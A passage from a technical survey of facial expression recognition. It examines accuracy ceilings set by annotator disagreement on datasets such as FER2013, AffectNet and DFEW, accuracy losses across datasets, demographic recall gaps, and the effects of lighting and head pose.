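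FER2013's labels have a similar history, so votes collected later cannot set a strict ceiling for scores on the original labels. Albanie and Vedaldi's annotators agreed on roughly 65% of FER2013 faces. That level of agreement would put the ceiling for labels from those annotators between 65% and 81%, but the published scores of around 75% are measured against different labels.

Estimating the ceiling from the largest vote share also gives too high a figure when few people label each image. If three people label the face with the 60–40 split, the largest share will be either two-thirds or 100%, and it averages 76%. With ten people it averages 65%, still above the true 60%. The agreement rate doesn't have this bias, even with two annotators per image, which is the main reason for using the limits.

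*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the lowest possible error in sorting short written comments into seven emotion categories, using an average of 3.4 annotators per comment. The estimate ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical correction. The classifier's error was 38.8%, so it was either 13 points above the minimum or already at it.

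Some of the disagreement also comes from slips that another annotator would not repeat. When Inoshita removed the estimated share of these, the lowest figure fell to 19.7%. The only conclusion that held in every check was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable. Most AffectNet images have a single annotator, so even this sort of estimate is impossible from the public labels alone.

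### AffectNet's 60.7%

The plain AlexNet that Mollahosseini and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 72% on AffectNet's doubly annotated images. This contradicts the claim that 60.7%, measured on the same images, is the dataset's accuracy ceiling.

Part of that gap arises because the annotators had eleven categories to choose from and AlexNet had eight. Mollahosseini and colleagues published a table of how often one annotator chose each of the eleven categories for each label the other gave. Dropping the three extra categories and rescaling each row to 100% gives the agreement on the eight expressions alone. When one annotator chose neutral, the other chose neutral 50.8% of the time and any of the eight expressions, including neutral, 81.9% of the time, so the rescaled agreement is 50.8 / 81.9, or 62.0%.

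| Label from one annotator | Other annotator agreed, eleven categories | Rescaled to eight expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.8% | 62.0% |
| Happy | 79.6% | 86.1% |
| Sad | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Surprise | 66.5% | 72.9% |
| Fear | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Disgust | 67.6% | 72.7% |
| Anger | 62.3% | 69.7% |
| Contempt | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Average | 65.6% | 71.8% |

The unweighted average suits the balanced AffectNet validation set. It suggests that a second annotator, restricted to the eight expressions, would match about 72% of the validation labels. That annotator would see only the image, like a classifier, so the ceiling cannot be lower than 72%. It could be much higher, perhaps up to 85%, the square root of 0.718. This upper figure is only a rough guide, because the validation images were chosen by their labels, which violates an assumption of the proof.

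Fard and colleagues report how many images in each category were annotated twice. Weighting the table by these counts to reflect the natural class mix raises agreement on eight expressions to about 76%, which is consistent with an accuracy ceiling between 76% and 87%. AlexNet's 72% accuracy is below that range, so it needs no special explanation.

The table should be treated with caution because its annotators do not appear to have been interchangeable. If they were, about as many faces would have been labelled happy first and contempt second as the reverse. The published percentages and Fard and colleagues' counts imply roughly 340 faces in one direction and 66 in the other. Apparently one set of labels came from people who used "contempt" much more freely.

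The result therefore depends on which set of labels is the reference. With the other set, agreement on contempt falls from 71% to about 47%, and the average over the eight expressions from 72% to about 67%. A second annotator would score between 67% and 72% on the validation set. The best classifiers score about 65%, which is slightly below a second annotator and probably further below the ceiling, although a comparison with 60.7% suggests the opposite.

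### How classifiers outscore people

On FER2013, classifiers passed the human accuracy of 65% in 2013. They could have done this by choosing the most common label more consistently than people do, without detecting anything in a face that people miss. In the example with six neutral and four sad votes, a person matches another annotator 52% of the time, while a classifier that always outputs "neutral" matches 60% of the time.

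A network trained on FER2013 also has the advantage of learning from the dataset's labels where its makers drew the line between, say, sad and neutral. The people in the human tests mostly had to rely on their own idea of where that line should be.

Perfect consistency cannot raise a network's score above the ceiling, but learning the habits of particular annotators can. Suppose one annotator labels faint smiles happy, another labels them neutral, and each handles half of the images. The ceiling for faint smiles is then 50%. But if the first annotator received mostly studio portraits and the second mostly snapshots, a network could use the background and lighting to predict which annotator labeled each image, and could score close to 100% on faint smiles.

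Evidence from other fields suggests that models can learn the judgement of particular annotators. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, a study summarised in the blog post *Annotators vs. Tasks* (2022), found that models performed better when told who had labelled an item, and that they could recognise the most productive annotators. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that classifiers of brain recordings exceeded the usual agreement between experts on one dataset. It attributes this to the dataset having been labelled by a single team, whose judgement the models could learn. On a second dataset, the models only approached the upper end of the usual range of expert agreement, 82% to 88%.

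Duplicate images can also raise a score above the limit set by annotator disagreement. If a test photograph also appears in the training set with the same label, a network can memorise that label, however odd it is. Some duplicates were removed from FER2013, but others may remain. If 5% of the test images had memorised duplicates, a network that was right on 70% of the others would score 71.5%, a gain larger than most of the gaps between successive records.

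*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) concludes that a classifier which beats a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. Inoshita likewise treats a score above the estimated ceiling on accuracy as a warning sign. Either the estimate was too low, test labels leaked into training, or the classifier and the ceiling were scored against different kinds of labels.

### FER2013 with ten votes per face

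In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) relabeled the FER2013 images to create FER+. They paid crowd workers to choose one of eight expressions for each face (the original seven and contempt) and mixed in test questions with known answers to catch careless work. At first they stopped collecting votes for an image as soon as two workers agreed, but the labels were poor, so they collected ten votes for every image.

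To see how many votes were necessary, Barsoum and colleagues took 10,000 images, treated the majority of each image's ten votes as correct and checked how often a smaller group reached the same answer. Three workers matched it for 46% of the images, five for about 67% and seven for more than 80%. The figure for three workers is surprisingly low, and they do not explain how they counted ties. Even so, the labels became more stable with more votes.

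Scores rose sharply with the FER+ labels. Kim and Wallraven cite 70.22% as the baseline on FER2013 and 89.75% for a later system on FER+. The two figures come from different networks, but better networks explain little of the gap, because the best scores on the original labels have stayed in the seventies. A FER+ label, chosen by a majority of ten votes, is far more predictable than an original label, which was a search term that passed a check. The new labels were used for training as well as testing, so the rise reflects both better training data and more predictable test labels, and these scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

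The relabelling also changed which images count and how often each expression occurs. Barsoum and colleagues published their confusion matrix in percentages, which imply a total of 3,336 test images. The network classified 2,850 of these (85.4%) correctly. The original test set has 3,589 images, so 253 (7%) are missing. These may be faces for which no expression won the vote, or pictures without a usable face. If all of them counted as errors, accuracy would be 79.4%.

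The class mix changed even more. About 35% of the remaining test faces are neutral and under 3% are fearful, compared with 17% and 14% of FER2013 under the original labels. Neutral is one of the network's best categories and fear one of its worst. With the same recall for each expression but the original class mix, the network's accuracy would be about 80%. Its average recall over the eight expressions was only 63%, partly because it correctly classified just six of the 43 disgusted or contemptuous faces in the test set (19 disgusted and 24 contemptuous).

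The changed class mix accounts for nearly six percentage points of the improvement, and the missing images may account for several more. The two adjustments overlap, so they cannot be added. Relabelling probably raised the maximum measurable accuracy, but by less than the rise from 70% to 90% suggests.

### Videos with ten votes each

Each film clip in DFEW has ten annotator votes, so researchers can compare accuracy at different levels of agreement within one dataset. Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a general model for images and text, on four-fifths of the 11,697 test clips and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until it had classified every clip. It matched the majority label on 75.40% of them.

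After training on DFEW, the model had an average recall of 51.75% on clips where six of the ten annotators agreed and 82.43% where all ten did. Without that training, it scored lower, but the gap was nearly as large (37.65% against 67.43%). Rare expressions do not explain the pattern, because after Pandey and colleagues adjusted for the majority emotion, each additional agreeing annotator still multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6 for the fine-tuned versions.

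The majority label on clips with six votes is probably shaky, and another ten annotators might well have chosen a different one. These clips may also be harder for both people and models to read because the face is dark, turned away or barely moving. Pandey and colleagues did not separate these causes. Accuracy on the unanimous clips was 82.43%, and most of the remaining errors there must have causes other than annotator disagreement, since there was hardly any.

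The overall score also leaves out the most disputed quarter of DFEW's clips, on which no expression received six votes.

Pandey and colleagues then examined the fine-tuned model's 2,642 errors on disputed clips, those with at least one dissenting vote. In 69.45% of these errors, the model chose an expression that at least one annotator had also chosen.

Some of those matches would occur by chance, so Pandey and colleagues shuffled the wrong answers within groups of similar clips, as they had for the untrained model.

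If 30% of the model's wrong answers in a group are "sad" and 10% are "fear", a clip whose only dissenting votes were for sad has a 30% chance of a match after shuffling, and a clip with dissenting votes for both has a 40% chance. Shuffling therefore preserves the model's usual confusions and the number of alternatives annotators chose for each clip. It removes only the link between each wrong answer and its clip.

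After 5,000 shuffles, the average match rate was 41.48%, and no single shuffle reached the observed 69.45%. The difference amounts to about 740 clips, or 6% of the whole test set. Stricter tests gave the same result:

| Errors of the fine-tuned model | Matched | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Any dissenting vote | 69.45% | 41.48% |
| The most common dissenting label | 59.01% | 32.45% |
| Clips with a single dissenting vote | 44.99% | 26.08% |

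The excess was largest for clips with a neutral majority (33 points) and smallest for disgust (13 points). A different model, Gemma 4, also exceeded its baseline (64.33% against 50.78%) without any training on DFEW. On MAFW, another video collection, which has eleven categories, both models matched the annotated alternatives more often than expected from shuffling.

The model's matches with dissenting votes change how the 75.40% accuracy should be read. On another 15.69% of test clips, the model gave an answer that at least one annotator had chosen. It gave an answer that no annotator had chosen, or no usable answer, on only 8.92%. Not all of the 15.69% should be counted as correct, because an annotator may have made a mistake or shared a bias with the model. The shuffled answers also matched many dissenting votes without any link to the clip.

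## How much accuracy is lost on photographs from another dataset?

A classifier that correctly labels 92% of the test images in one dataset can score below 50% on another set of web photographs with the same seven categories. Three networks tested on three datasets scored 17 points lower on average when they had been trained on a different dataset than when they had been trained on the one used for testing. The cause is domain shift, a difference between the data a network is trained on and the data it is used on.

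### Images, class mix and labelling conventions

Let *x* be an image of a face and *y* its label. Two datasets can differ in:

- The images. P(*x* | *y*), the range of images that carry a given label, changes. Happy faces are in colour in RAF-DB but grey and only 48×48 pixels in FER2013.
- The class mix. P(*y*), the share of images with each label, changes. Fear makes up 14.3% of FER2013's training images and 2.3% of RAF-DB's.
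- The labelling conventions. P(*y* | *x*), the chance that a given face receives each label, changes because annotators draw the lines elsewhere. One team calls a faint smile happy and another calls it neutral.

A change in class mix can cause errors even when the faces look alike. Suppose a wide-eyed face with an open mouth is equally typical of fear and surprise. In FER2013, where 14.3% of faces are fearful and 11.0% surprised, "fear" is the better guess and is right 14.3 / (14.3 + 11.0) = 57% of the time. In RAF-DB, with 2.3% fear and 10.5% surprise, the same guess is right only 18% of the time. P(*y* | *x*) has also changed, without any change in how annotators judge expressions, so the three kinds of shift overlap.

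### Three networks on three datasets

Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat tested cross-dataset accuracy directly in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*. They took three networks that their developers had presented as state of the art, trained each separately on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, and tested every version on all three datasets. The table gives accuracy followed by average F1, both in percent.

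| Network | Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 67 / 67 | 75 / 63 | 54 / 39 |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 49 / 47 | 92 / 87 | 52 / 39 |
| POSTER++ | ExpW | 42 / 36 | 77 / 59 | 73 / 50 |
| DAN | AffectNet | 62 / 62 | 65 / 53 | 46 / 34 |
| DAN | RAF-DB | 40 / 39 | 76 / 68 | 37 / 28 |
| DAN | ExpW | 44 / 43 | 65 / 52 | 60 / 44 |
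| DMUE | AffectNet | 62 / 62 | 62 / 53 | 39 / 31 |
| DMUE | RAF-DB | 45 / 44 | 80 / 73 | 47 / 35 |
| DMUE | ExpW | 48 / 46 | 75 / 60 | 65 / 49 |

POSTER++ scored 75% on RAF-DB when trained on AffectNet, 17 points lower than the 92% it scored on the same images when trained on RAF-DB. The AffectNet-trained version scored only 67% on AffectNet itself, because RAF-DB is an easier test.

Comparing a network's scores on two different test sets exaggerates the loss when the second set is harder. POSTER++ trained on RAF-DB scored 92% on RAF-DB and 49% on AffectNet, a drop of 43 points. The version trained on AffectNet scored 67% there, so 25 of the 43 points reflect a harder test and 18 reflect training on a different dataset. Comparisons are fair only between networks tested on the same images. Measured that way, training on another dataset lowered accuracy by 15 to 25 points for POSTER++, 11 to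 23 for DAN and 5 to 26 for DMUE.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2023), which introduced S2D, shows that comparing networks by how much accuracy they lose can easily mislead. Its network trained on RAF-DB lost 14.86% when tested on FER+, while the one trained on AffectNet lost only 2.1%, and the paper concludes that the AffectNet version seems more robust. But it also reports that the RAF-DB version scored higher on FER+, which makes that version the better choice for photographs like those in FER+.

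Models sometimes rank differently by F1 than by accuracy. On RAF-DB, POSTER++ trained on ExpW has higher accuracy than the version trained on AffectNet (77% against 75%) but lower F1 (59% against 63%). ExpW consists largely of happy and neutral faces. When Jamróz and colleagues tested the ExpW version on AffectNet, it classified too many faces as neutral and did worst on anger, disgust and fear, the rarest labels in its training data.

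Higher accuracy on the dataset a network was trained on does not guarantee higher accuracy on other datasets. Among the networks trained on ExpW, POSTER++ was the most accurate on ExpW and the least accurate on AffectNet. *Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) reports a similar result for two other methods. EAC was clearly more accurate than the older SCN on test images from the training dataset, but about equal or worse on other datasets.

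### Tests that include FER2013

In *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on each of twelve datasets and tested it on all the others. Six datasets contain expressions posed in a laboratory, and six contain images from the web, films or online videos. Average accuracy was 76.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 42.0% when they came from different ones. Colour and crude misalignment cannot explain the loss, because every image was converted to grey and the eyes were aligned.

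That 34-point loss is larger than a user of web photographs should expect, because the laboratory datasets had at most 1,152 training images each. The losses are smaller among the three large web collections (accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs):

| Trained on | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on FER2013 | Tested on AffectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 85.3 | 54.6 | 45.3 |
| FER2013 | 65.0 | 70.5 | 43.2 |
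| AffectNet | 79.8 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| All eleven other datasets | 78.6 | 58.5 | 48.6 |

On average, a tenfold increase in training images raised accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset by 10.2 points. Size may not explain the whole gain, since the largest datasets also contain the most varied photographs. On SFEW, a set of film stills with only 743 training images, the network trained on the eleven other datasets was nine points more accurate than the one trained on SFEW itself.

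FER2013 did not follow this pattern. The network scored 57.7% on it after training on AffectNet alone and 58.5% after training on all eleven other datasets. Those eleven contain about 257,000 training images, nine times as many as FER2013, but the network still scored 12 points lower than the version trained on FER2013. More photographs of the same sort would probably not close that gap. Something particular to FER2013 must explain it, such as its tiny images or unusual labels.

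Better networks have also gained less on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones. POSTER++ beats ResNet-50 on AffectNet by 11 points (67% against 56%) when both are trained on AffectNet, but by only four points (49% against 45%) when both are trained on RAF-DB. *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias* (Li and Deng, 2019) had already reported 49% with an older network, VGG-Face, trained on a slightly enlarged RAF-DB.

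*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) trained a standard network, XceptionNet, on three web datasets at a time and tested it on the fourth. The network scored 45.9% on AffectNet, close to the 48.6% in the table above, and 44.0% on ExpW. The other two results are harder to believe. It scored 71.2% on FER2013 without training on it, which equals the score of the 2013 contest winner, but only 60.1% on RAF-DB, which is usually the easier dataset. Swapping the two figures would bring both closer to those of Suresh and colleagues, but a mix-up is only a guess.

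Suresh and colleagues found that three commercial services also scored lower than networks trained on each dataset. On average, Amazon Rekognition scored 30 points lower, Face++ 25 and Microsoft Azure 17 (on seven of the twelve datasets). Some of the gap comes from mismatched categories, since Rekognition has no neutral option. Failures before classification also contribute. Face++ found no face in 67.9% of FER2013's test images, for reasons Suresh and colleagues could not identify.

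### The effect of class mix alone

If class *k* makes up a share π_k of the test images and the classifier's recall on it is r_k, then:

accuracy = Σ π_k r_k

When only the class mix changes, the recalls stay the same, so a classifier with similar recall for every expression loses nothing.

The balanced version of AffectNet's test set differs from the original only in its class mix, so comparing results on the two isolates the effect of that mix. Mollahosseini and colleagues randomly balanced the set 200 times and averaged the results.

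| Classifier | As collected | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on the natural class mix | 72% | 54% |
| AlexNet, rare expressions repeated in training | 68% | 57% |
| AlexNet, common expressions cut to 15,000 images | 68% | 58% |
| AlexNet, heavier penalties for errors on rare expressions | 64% | 63% |
| Microsoft's commercial service | 68% | 48% |

The plain network lost 18 points, about as much as the average loss from training on another dataset in the tests by Jamróz and colleagues. The accuracy of the version with heavier penalties hardly changed, because its recall no longer depended on how common an expression was. Recall was 73% for happy, 70% for fear and 69% for disgust. Putting its eight recalls into the formula gives about 66% for AffectNet's natural class mix and 65% for a balanced one, within two points of the measured scores.

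Some of the accuracy lost between datasets therefore comes from a change in the mix of expressions. POSTER++ trained on ExpW lost 31 points of accuracy between ExpW and the balanced AffectNet images, but only 14 points of average F1. The version trained on RAF-DB lost 43 points of accuracy and 40 of average F1, so class mix probably explains little of its drop. F1 is only a rough guide here, because balancing a test set also raises precision for rare expressions, which can hide some of the loss.

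### Can a network tell which dataset a photograph came from?

Facial expression datasets differ enough that a classifier can often tell which one a photograph came from. Li and Deng took 500 training images from each of seven datasets, aligned the faces, scaled them to the same size and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 79% of the time on people who were not in the training images, compared with 14% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. The laboratory datasets were the easiest to recognise. AffectNet and RAF-DB were the hardest, which Li and Deng attributed to the variety in those datasets.

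Hosseini and colleagues repeated the test with XceptionNet on four web datasets. The network readily identified FER2013, ExpW and AffectNet, but confused RAF-DB with ExpW and AffectNet. The researchers attribute the network's ability to tell datasets apart to traces of how each was made, including resolution, cropping, background, lighting and image compression. The result for FER2013 is less informative than the others because almost any network could spot that it was the only grey dataset of the four and that its images had been enlarged from a very low resolution.

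A compression artefact can reveal which dataset a photograph came from without hiding the smile, so such traces need not reduce accuracy. But a network trained on several datasets may learn to use them as clues to the expression. Fear is six times as common in FER2013 as in RAF-DB, so a network trained on both could learn to associate grey, blurred faces with fear, and then predict fear too often in footage from a cheap camera. These experiments show that the clues exist, but not how far expression classifiers rely on them. The next section discusses lighting, head pose and covered faces, which can also hide the expression itself.

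### Different labels for the same face

Li and Deng argue that annotators in different projects understand the categories differently, and that most methods for adapting a classifier to a new dataset wrongly assume they understand them the same way. Their own evidence is indirect, because differences between the images could also have caused the drop in accuracy they found between datasets.

*Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) found that the use of the label "happy" differed strongly between men's and women's faces in AffectNet and ExpW, but less so in RAF-DB. A network trained on AffectNet could learn this difference and score lower on RAF-DB as a result. The bias for "angry" was consistent across all the web datasets, so training on one and testing on another would not reveal it. Labels for individual muscle movements mostly showed no such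 bias. The paper attributes this to annotators judging an expression from the whole face, including its apparent sex, but a muscle movement from one small area.

FER2013 and FER+ have different labels for nearly the same photographs, so comparing results on them gives a rough estimate of how much labels matter. Suresh and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained on RAF-DB, scored 54.6% with the original FER2013 labels. S2D scored 92.57% on RAF-DB and 14.86 points lower, about 78%, with the FER+ labels. S2D is the better network, but its seven-point lead on RAF-DB is too small to explain the 23-point gap between the two scores.

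Much of the difference, however, arises because FER+ is an easier test for every network, including those trained on it. Networks trained and tested on the same dataset score about 70% on FER2013 and 90% on FER+. Training on RAF-DB instead lowers accuracy by about 16 points with the original FER2013 labels and 12 with the FER+ labels. By these figures, FER2013's unusual labels explain roughly a quarter of the 16-point loss. The estimate combines results from several networks, and FER+ also has a different class mix, so the true share could be much smaller or larger.

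### How much each kind of shift explains

The effect of class mix is the easiest to calculate. For AffectNet, it ranges from 1 to 18 points, depending on how the network was trained. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining loss comes from the images and how much from labelling conventions, because a new dataset nearly always changes both.

One approach is to correct for a single kind of shift and see how much accuracy returns. Li and Deng did this with networks trained on their enlarged RAF-DB, using unlabelled images from the new dataset:

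| Tested on | No correction | Overall image statistics matched | Class mix and each expression matched too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 49.29% | 48.76% | 51.84% |
| SFEW | 52.67% | 52.81% | 54.34% |
| FER2013 | 55.38% | 56.54% | 58.21% |

Matching the two datasets' overall image statistics made almost no difference, and it slightly reduced accuracy on AffectNet. Li and Deng attribute this to the different mix of expressions in each dataset. If one has many more happy faces, matching the overall statistics pushes some faces towards the wrong expression. The full correction recovered about two to three points.

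Images and class mix may account for far more of the loss than the two or three points this method recovered. The method had to guess the labels of the new images, and nearly half its guesses were wrong. A direct measurement would need annotators from one project to relabel a random sample of the other's photographs. Scoring the same outputs against both sets of labels would then isolate the effect of labelling conventions.

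### Age, sex and ethnicity

A change in the people photographed is also a domain shift. Hosseini and colleagues used the DeepFace software to estimate the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in AffectNet, FER2013, RAF-DB and ExpW. DeepFace classified 59.1% of the faces as White, 13.5% as Asian, 8.3% as Black and 1.9% as Indian. It estimated that 98.4% were between 16 and 53 years old, 0.3% were younger and 1.0% were older.

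The age figures are doubtful. When Mollahosseini and colleagues ran Microsoft's software on 50,000 AffectNet images, it estimated that 10.9% of the people were under ten and 13.8% were 50 or over. AffectNet supplies most of the images in the combined data, so Microsoft's software and DeepFace cannot both be right. DeepFace may have assigned many children and older people to the middle age groups.

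Hosseini and colleagues then trained seven networks on the four datasets together and scored the difference in recall between groups from 0 (no difference) to 100. Averaged over the expressions, the networks' scores ranged from 12.0 to 14.7 for ethnicity, 4.3 to 7.5 for sex, and 2.1 to 4.6 for age. The low scores for age are weak evidence that recall is similar across age groups if the software put many people in the wrong group.

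For ethnicity, the differences were largest on some of the rarer expressions. POSTER, the most accurate of the seven networks on average, had a score of 25.0 for fear and 8.2 for happiness. Some of these results are based on few photographs, since fearful Black faces make up about 0.1% of the combined data. The test also pooled datasets of unequal difficulty, so a group that appears mostly in ExpW will have lower recall even if ethnicity has no effect. Biased labels are a less likely explanation, because *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* found no systematic differences in labelling between racial groups. It did find that annotators generally labelled younger people happy more often than older people, though the size of the difference varied between datasets.

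Researchers often use JAFFE, a set of 213 posed photographs of ten Japanese women, to test whether a classifier works across cultures. *Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) suggests it for this purpose. The loss on JAFFE looks large. In tests by Suresh and colleagues, a network trained on JAFFE scored 90.9% on it, while one trained on the eleven other datasets scored 51.8%.

But the test set had only 22 images, which gives the 51.8% a margin of about ±21 points. The dataset includes only ten women, so the network trained on JAFFE itself had almost certainly seen the same faces during training, which would have inflated its score. Li and Deng trained on their enlarged RAF-DB, tested on all 213 JAFFE images and got 54%, compared with 78% on CK+ and 59% on Oulu-CASIA, two other laboratory datasets. JAFFE was the hardest of the three, but the 19-point gap between CK+ and Oulu-CASIA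 shows how much posed datasets can differ for other reasons. The 39-point loss on JAFFE therefore cannot be read as the effect of ethnicity.

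## What do lighting, head pose and occlusion do to accuracy?

Poor light, a turned head or a covered face can lower accuracy even when the dataset and its labels stay the same. Darkening the photographs in RAF-DB lowered the accuracy of seven networks by between 9 and 12 points. Covering 30% of each image lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and hiding the eye region of posed faces lowered it by 27. Estimates of the loss for heads turned more than 45 degrees range from under 2 points to 12, depending mostly on the network. In 2026, Georgiou and colleagues still listed extreme head poses, covered faces, uneven lighting, motion blur and low resolution among the reasons recognition outside the laboratory remains difficult.

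### Which processing step fails

The face detector may miss the face altogether. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) cites a test of commercial detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which made significantly more errors on poorly lit images. A classifier never sees a missed face, so the two steps multiply:

accuracy on all faces = share of faces detected × accuracy on detected faces

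If a detector finds 80% of the faces and the classifier labels 85% of those correctly, the system correctly labels 68% of all the faces. Tests on images already cropped to the face measure only the classifier's 85%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested five commercial services in *Benchmarking commercial emotion detection systems using realistic distortions of facial image datasets*, counting missed faces as errors. On 838 clear, posed photographs, four services found every face and the fifth found 97.4%, so missed faces had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 67.0% to 95.8%. They then rotated, cropped, brightened, darkened, blurred and added noise to the same photographs to imitate bad phone pictures, and some services handled these changes better than others.

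Even if the detector finds the face, the next model may misplace the landmarks. The landmark model in *FGTBT* (2026) had an average error of 4.47% of the distance between the eyes on faces in difficult light and 5.02% on blurred ones. With the eyes 100 pixels apart, that is four to five pixels, and a faint smile may not move the corners of the mouth much further. Mollahosseini and colleagues noted in 2017 that most landmark models of the time failed on FER2013's 48×48-pixel faces.

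Misplaced landmarks or face boxes distort the crop. Banerjee and colleagues found that their detection tool, MediaPipe, cropped many RAF-DB faces badly, including surprised and fearful ones, and they blame this for some of their network's errors. An open mouth lowers the chin, so a box that fits a relaxed face could cut off the part that shows surprise.

Cropping and alignment raise accuracy by one or two percentage points on ordinary web photographs. *Region Attention Networks for Pose and Occlusion Robust Facial Expression Recognition* (2019) reports that alignment raised a plain ResNet-18 from 86.50% to 87.60% on FER+ and from 49.00% to 50.32% on AffectNet. In *Compound Expression Recognition via Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a general model for images and text scored 89.78% on RAF-DB's aligned faces and 87.84% on the original photographs. Accuracy fell most for fear (from 73.6%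 to 69.2%) and least for sadness (from 88.1% to 86.9%).

Even in a perfectly cropped image, the features that show the expression may be in shadow, behind a hand or on the far side of the head. Most of the experiments below concern this problem, since they start from faces that a detector has already found.

### How many hard faces the benchmarks contain

In the 50,000 AffectNet images that Microsoft's software analysed for age, it also found the forehead covered in 4.5%, the mouth in 1.08% and the eyes in 0.49%, and glasses on 9.63% of the people. The average head angles were 0.0 degrees for pitch (nodding up or down), −0.7 for yaw (turning left or right) and −1.19 for roll (tilting towards a shoulder).

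Those averages don't show how many heads face forward. If half the people had turned 60 degrees left and half 60 degrees right, the average yaw would also be zero. Fard and colleagues have since added estimated angles for each image to AffectNet+, so anyone with the dataset can compute the spread.

The makers of Region Attention Networks (RAN) had already sorted the test images of three datasets. They looked through the images by hand for covered faces and used the OpenFace software to pick out heads with a yaw or pitch above 30 and 45 degrees. Their counts give these shares:

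| | FER+ test | RAF-DB test | AffectNet validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly covered, including glasses and masks | 16.9% | 24.0% | 17.1% |
| Partly covered by something else | 11.7% | 14.2% | 9.9% |
| Turned more than 30° | 32.6% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Turned more than 45° | 17.7% | 18.2% | 24.6% |

Something hid part of the lower face in 4.6% of the AffectNet validation images, about four times the automatic check's figure for covered mouths. The gap may partly reflect differences between the two samples, because the validation set has as many fearful and surprised faces as happy ones, and frightened people may raise their hands to their faces more often. But the software may also miss some covered mouths because it relies on finding a mouth.

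The share of turned heads is surprisingly high, but some of the heads counted as turned may face forward, because OpenFace derives the angle from landmarks, which are unreliable on small or blurred faces. True profiles are probably rare, since AffectNet contains only faces on which software could place landmarks, and *M2FPA* (2019) describes face collections from the web as having many nearly frontal faces and few profiles. None of these counts covers dark images.

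### Lighting

A pixel's brightness is roughly the light falling on the skin multiplied by the share the skin reflects. Suppose a crease beside the mouth looks 10% darker than the skin around it. In good light, the skin might have a brightness of 200 on a linear scale from 0 to 255 and the crease 180, a difference of 20 steps. With a tenth of the light, the values are 20 and 18, a difference of only 2. Camera noise of a few steps can hide that difference, and brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise as much as the crease.

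Uneven light causes errors by adding edges that are not part of the expression. A lamp to one side can cast a shadow beside the nose that resembles the fold of a smile or a sneer, and light from above can darken the eye sockets as a frown does. Too much light erases real folds from the image.

Wang, Zhang and Sankaranarayana (*LLDif*, 2024) measured the effect of darkness by darkening whole datasets in the photo editor Adobe Lightroom, changing exposure, white balance, highlights and shadows. The faces, expressions and labels stayed the same. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the networks they compared, including their own.

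| Network | RAF-DB | Darkened | FER+ | Darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | 92.21 | 80.76 | 86.46 | 81.44 |
| EAC | 90.35 | 78.72 | 86.18 | 80.46 |
| DAN | 89.70 | 79.27 | 85.48 | 80.97 |
| SCN | 87.03 | 75.20 | 83.11 | 74.95 |
| LLDif | 91.72 | 82.26 | 87.19 | 82.25 |

The darkened datasets include training images, so the networks could apparently learn from dark faces, but their accuracy on RAF-DB still fell by about ten points. This suggests that darkening removed much of the visual evidence of expression, and that unfamiliar images were not the only problem. The losses on FER+ were only about half as large, perhaps because its pictures are already grey and very small and so had less fine detail to lose.

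Real low light probably reduces accuracy more than darkening a photo in Lightroom does. A camera in a dim room adds noise and needs a longer exposure, which blurs anyone who moves, whereas the edited photo was sharp and well exposed to begin with.

Bad light can also push errors in one direction. *I am Only Happy When There is Light* (2022) tested FaceChannel, a network that estimates valence and arousal, and found that changed lighting and noise shifted its estimates upwards. People therefore appeared more positive or more excited than they were. Averaging over many frames reduces random errors but does not correct this kind of shift.

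Identity recognition is partly comparable to expression recognition. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* reports that two identity-recognition neural networks, tested on a laboratory set with graded lighting, became significantly less accurate in moderately bad light and drastically less accurate in poor light. Correcting the illumination and contrast beforehand helped considerably, but accuracy stayed far below its level in good light.

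### Head pose

Alignment can correct roll by rotating the picture, but it can't correct yaw or pitch, which change the view of the face. As a head turns, horizontal distances on the face shrink in the picture roughly with the cosine of the angle, to 87% at 30 degrees, 71% at 45 and 50% at 60. If a smile widens the mouth by 20%, turning the head 34 degrees makes the mouth look only as wide as a relaxed one seen from the front (1.2 × 0.83 = 1.0). Pitch does the same to vertical distances. Lowering the head brings the brows closer to the eyes in the picture, as a frown does. Beyond about 60 degrees of yaw, the far eye, brow and corner of the mouth start to disappear.

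Laboratory sets with fixed cameras can isolate the effect of head pose. The best known is Multi-PIE, with about 750,000 images of 337 people taken from many angles and under many lighting conditions. Mollahosseini and colleagues list an accuracy of 94.7% on it for one of their earlier networks, but that overall figure does not show how much accuracy was lost at each angle.

KDEF is smaller but has published results for each angle. It shows 70 amateur actors posing seven expressions, photographed from five angles between full left profile and full right profile. *A Lightweight Attention-based Deep Network via Multi-Scale Feature Fusion* (2024) tested a small network, LANMSFF, on all 4,900 images. The network scored 92.0% on frontal views, about 91% at 45 degrees, and 89.4% and 90.2% on the two profiles. Three earlier networks in the same comparison lost five or six percentage points between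 the frontal view and their worst angle.

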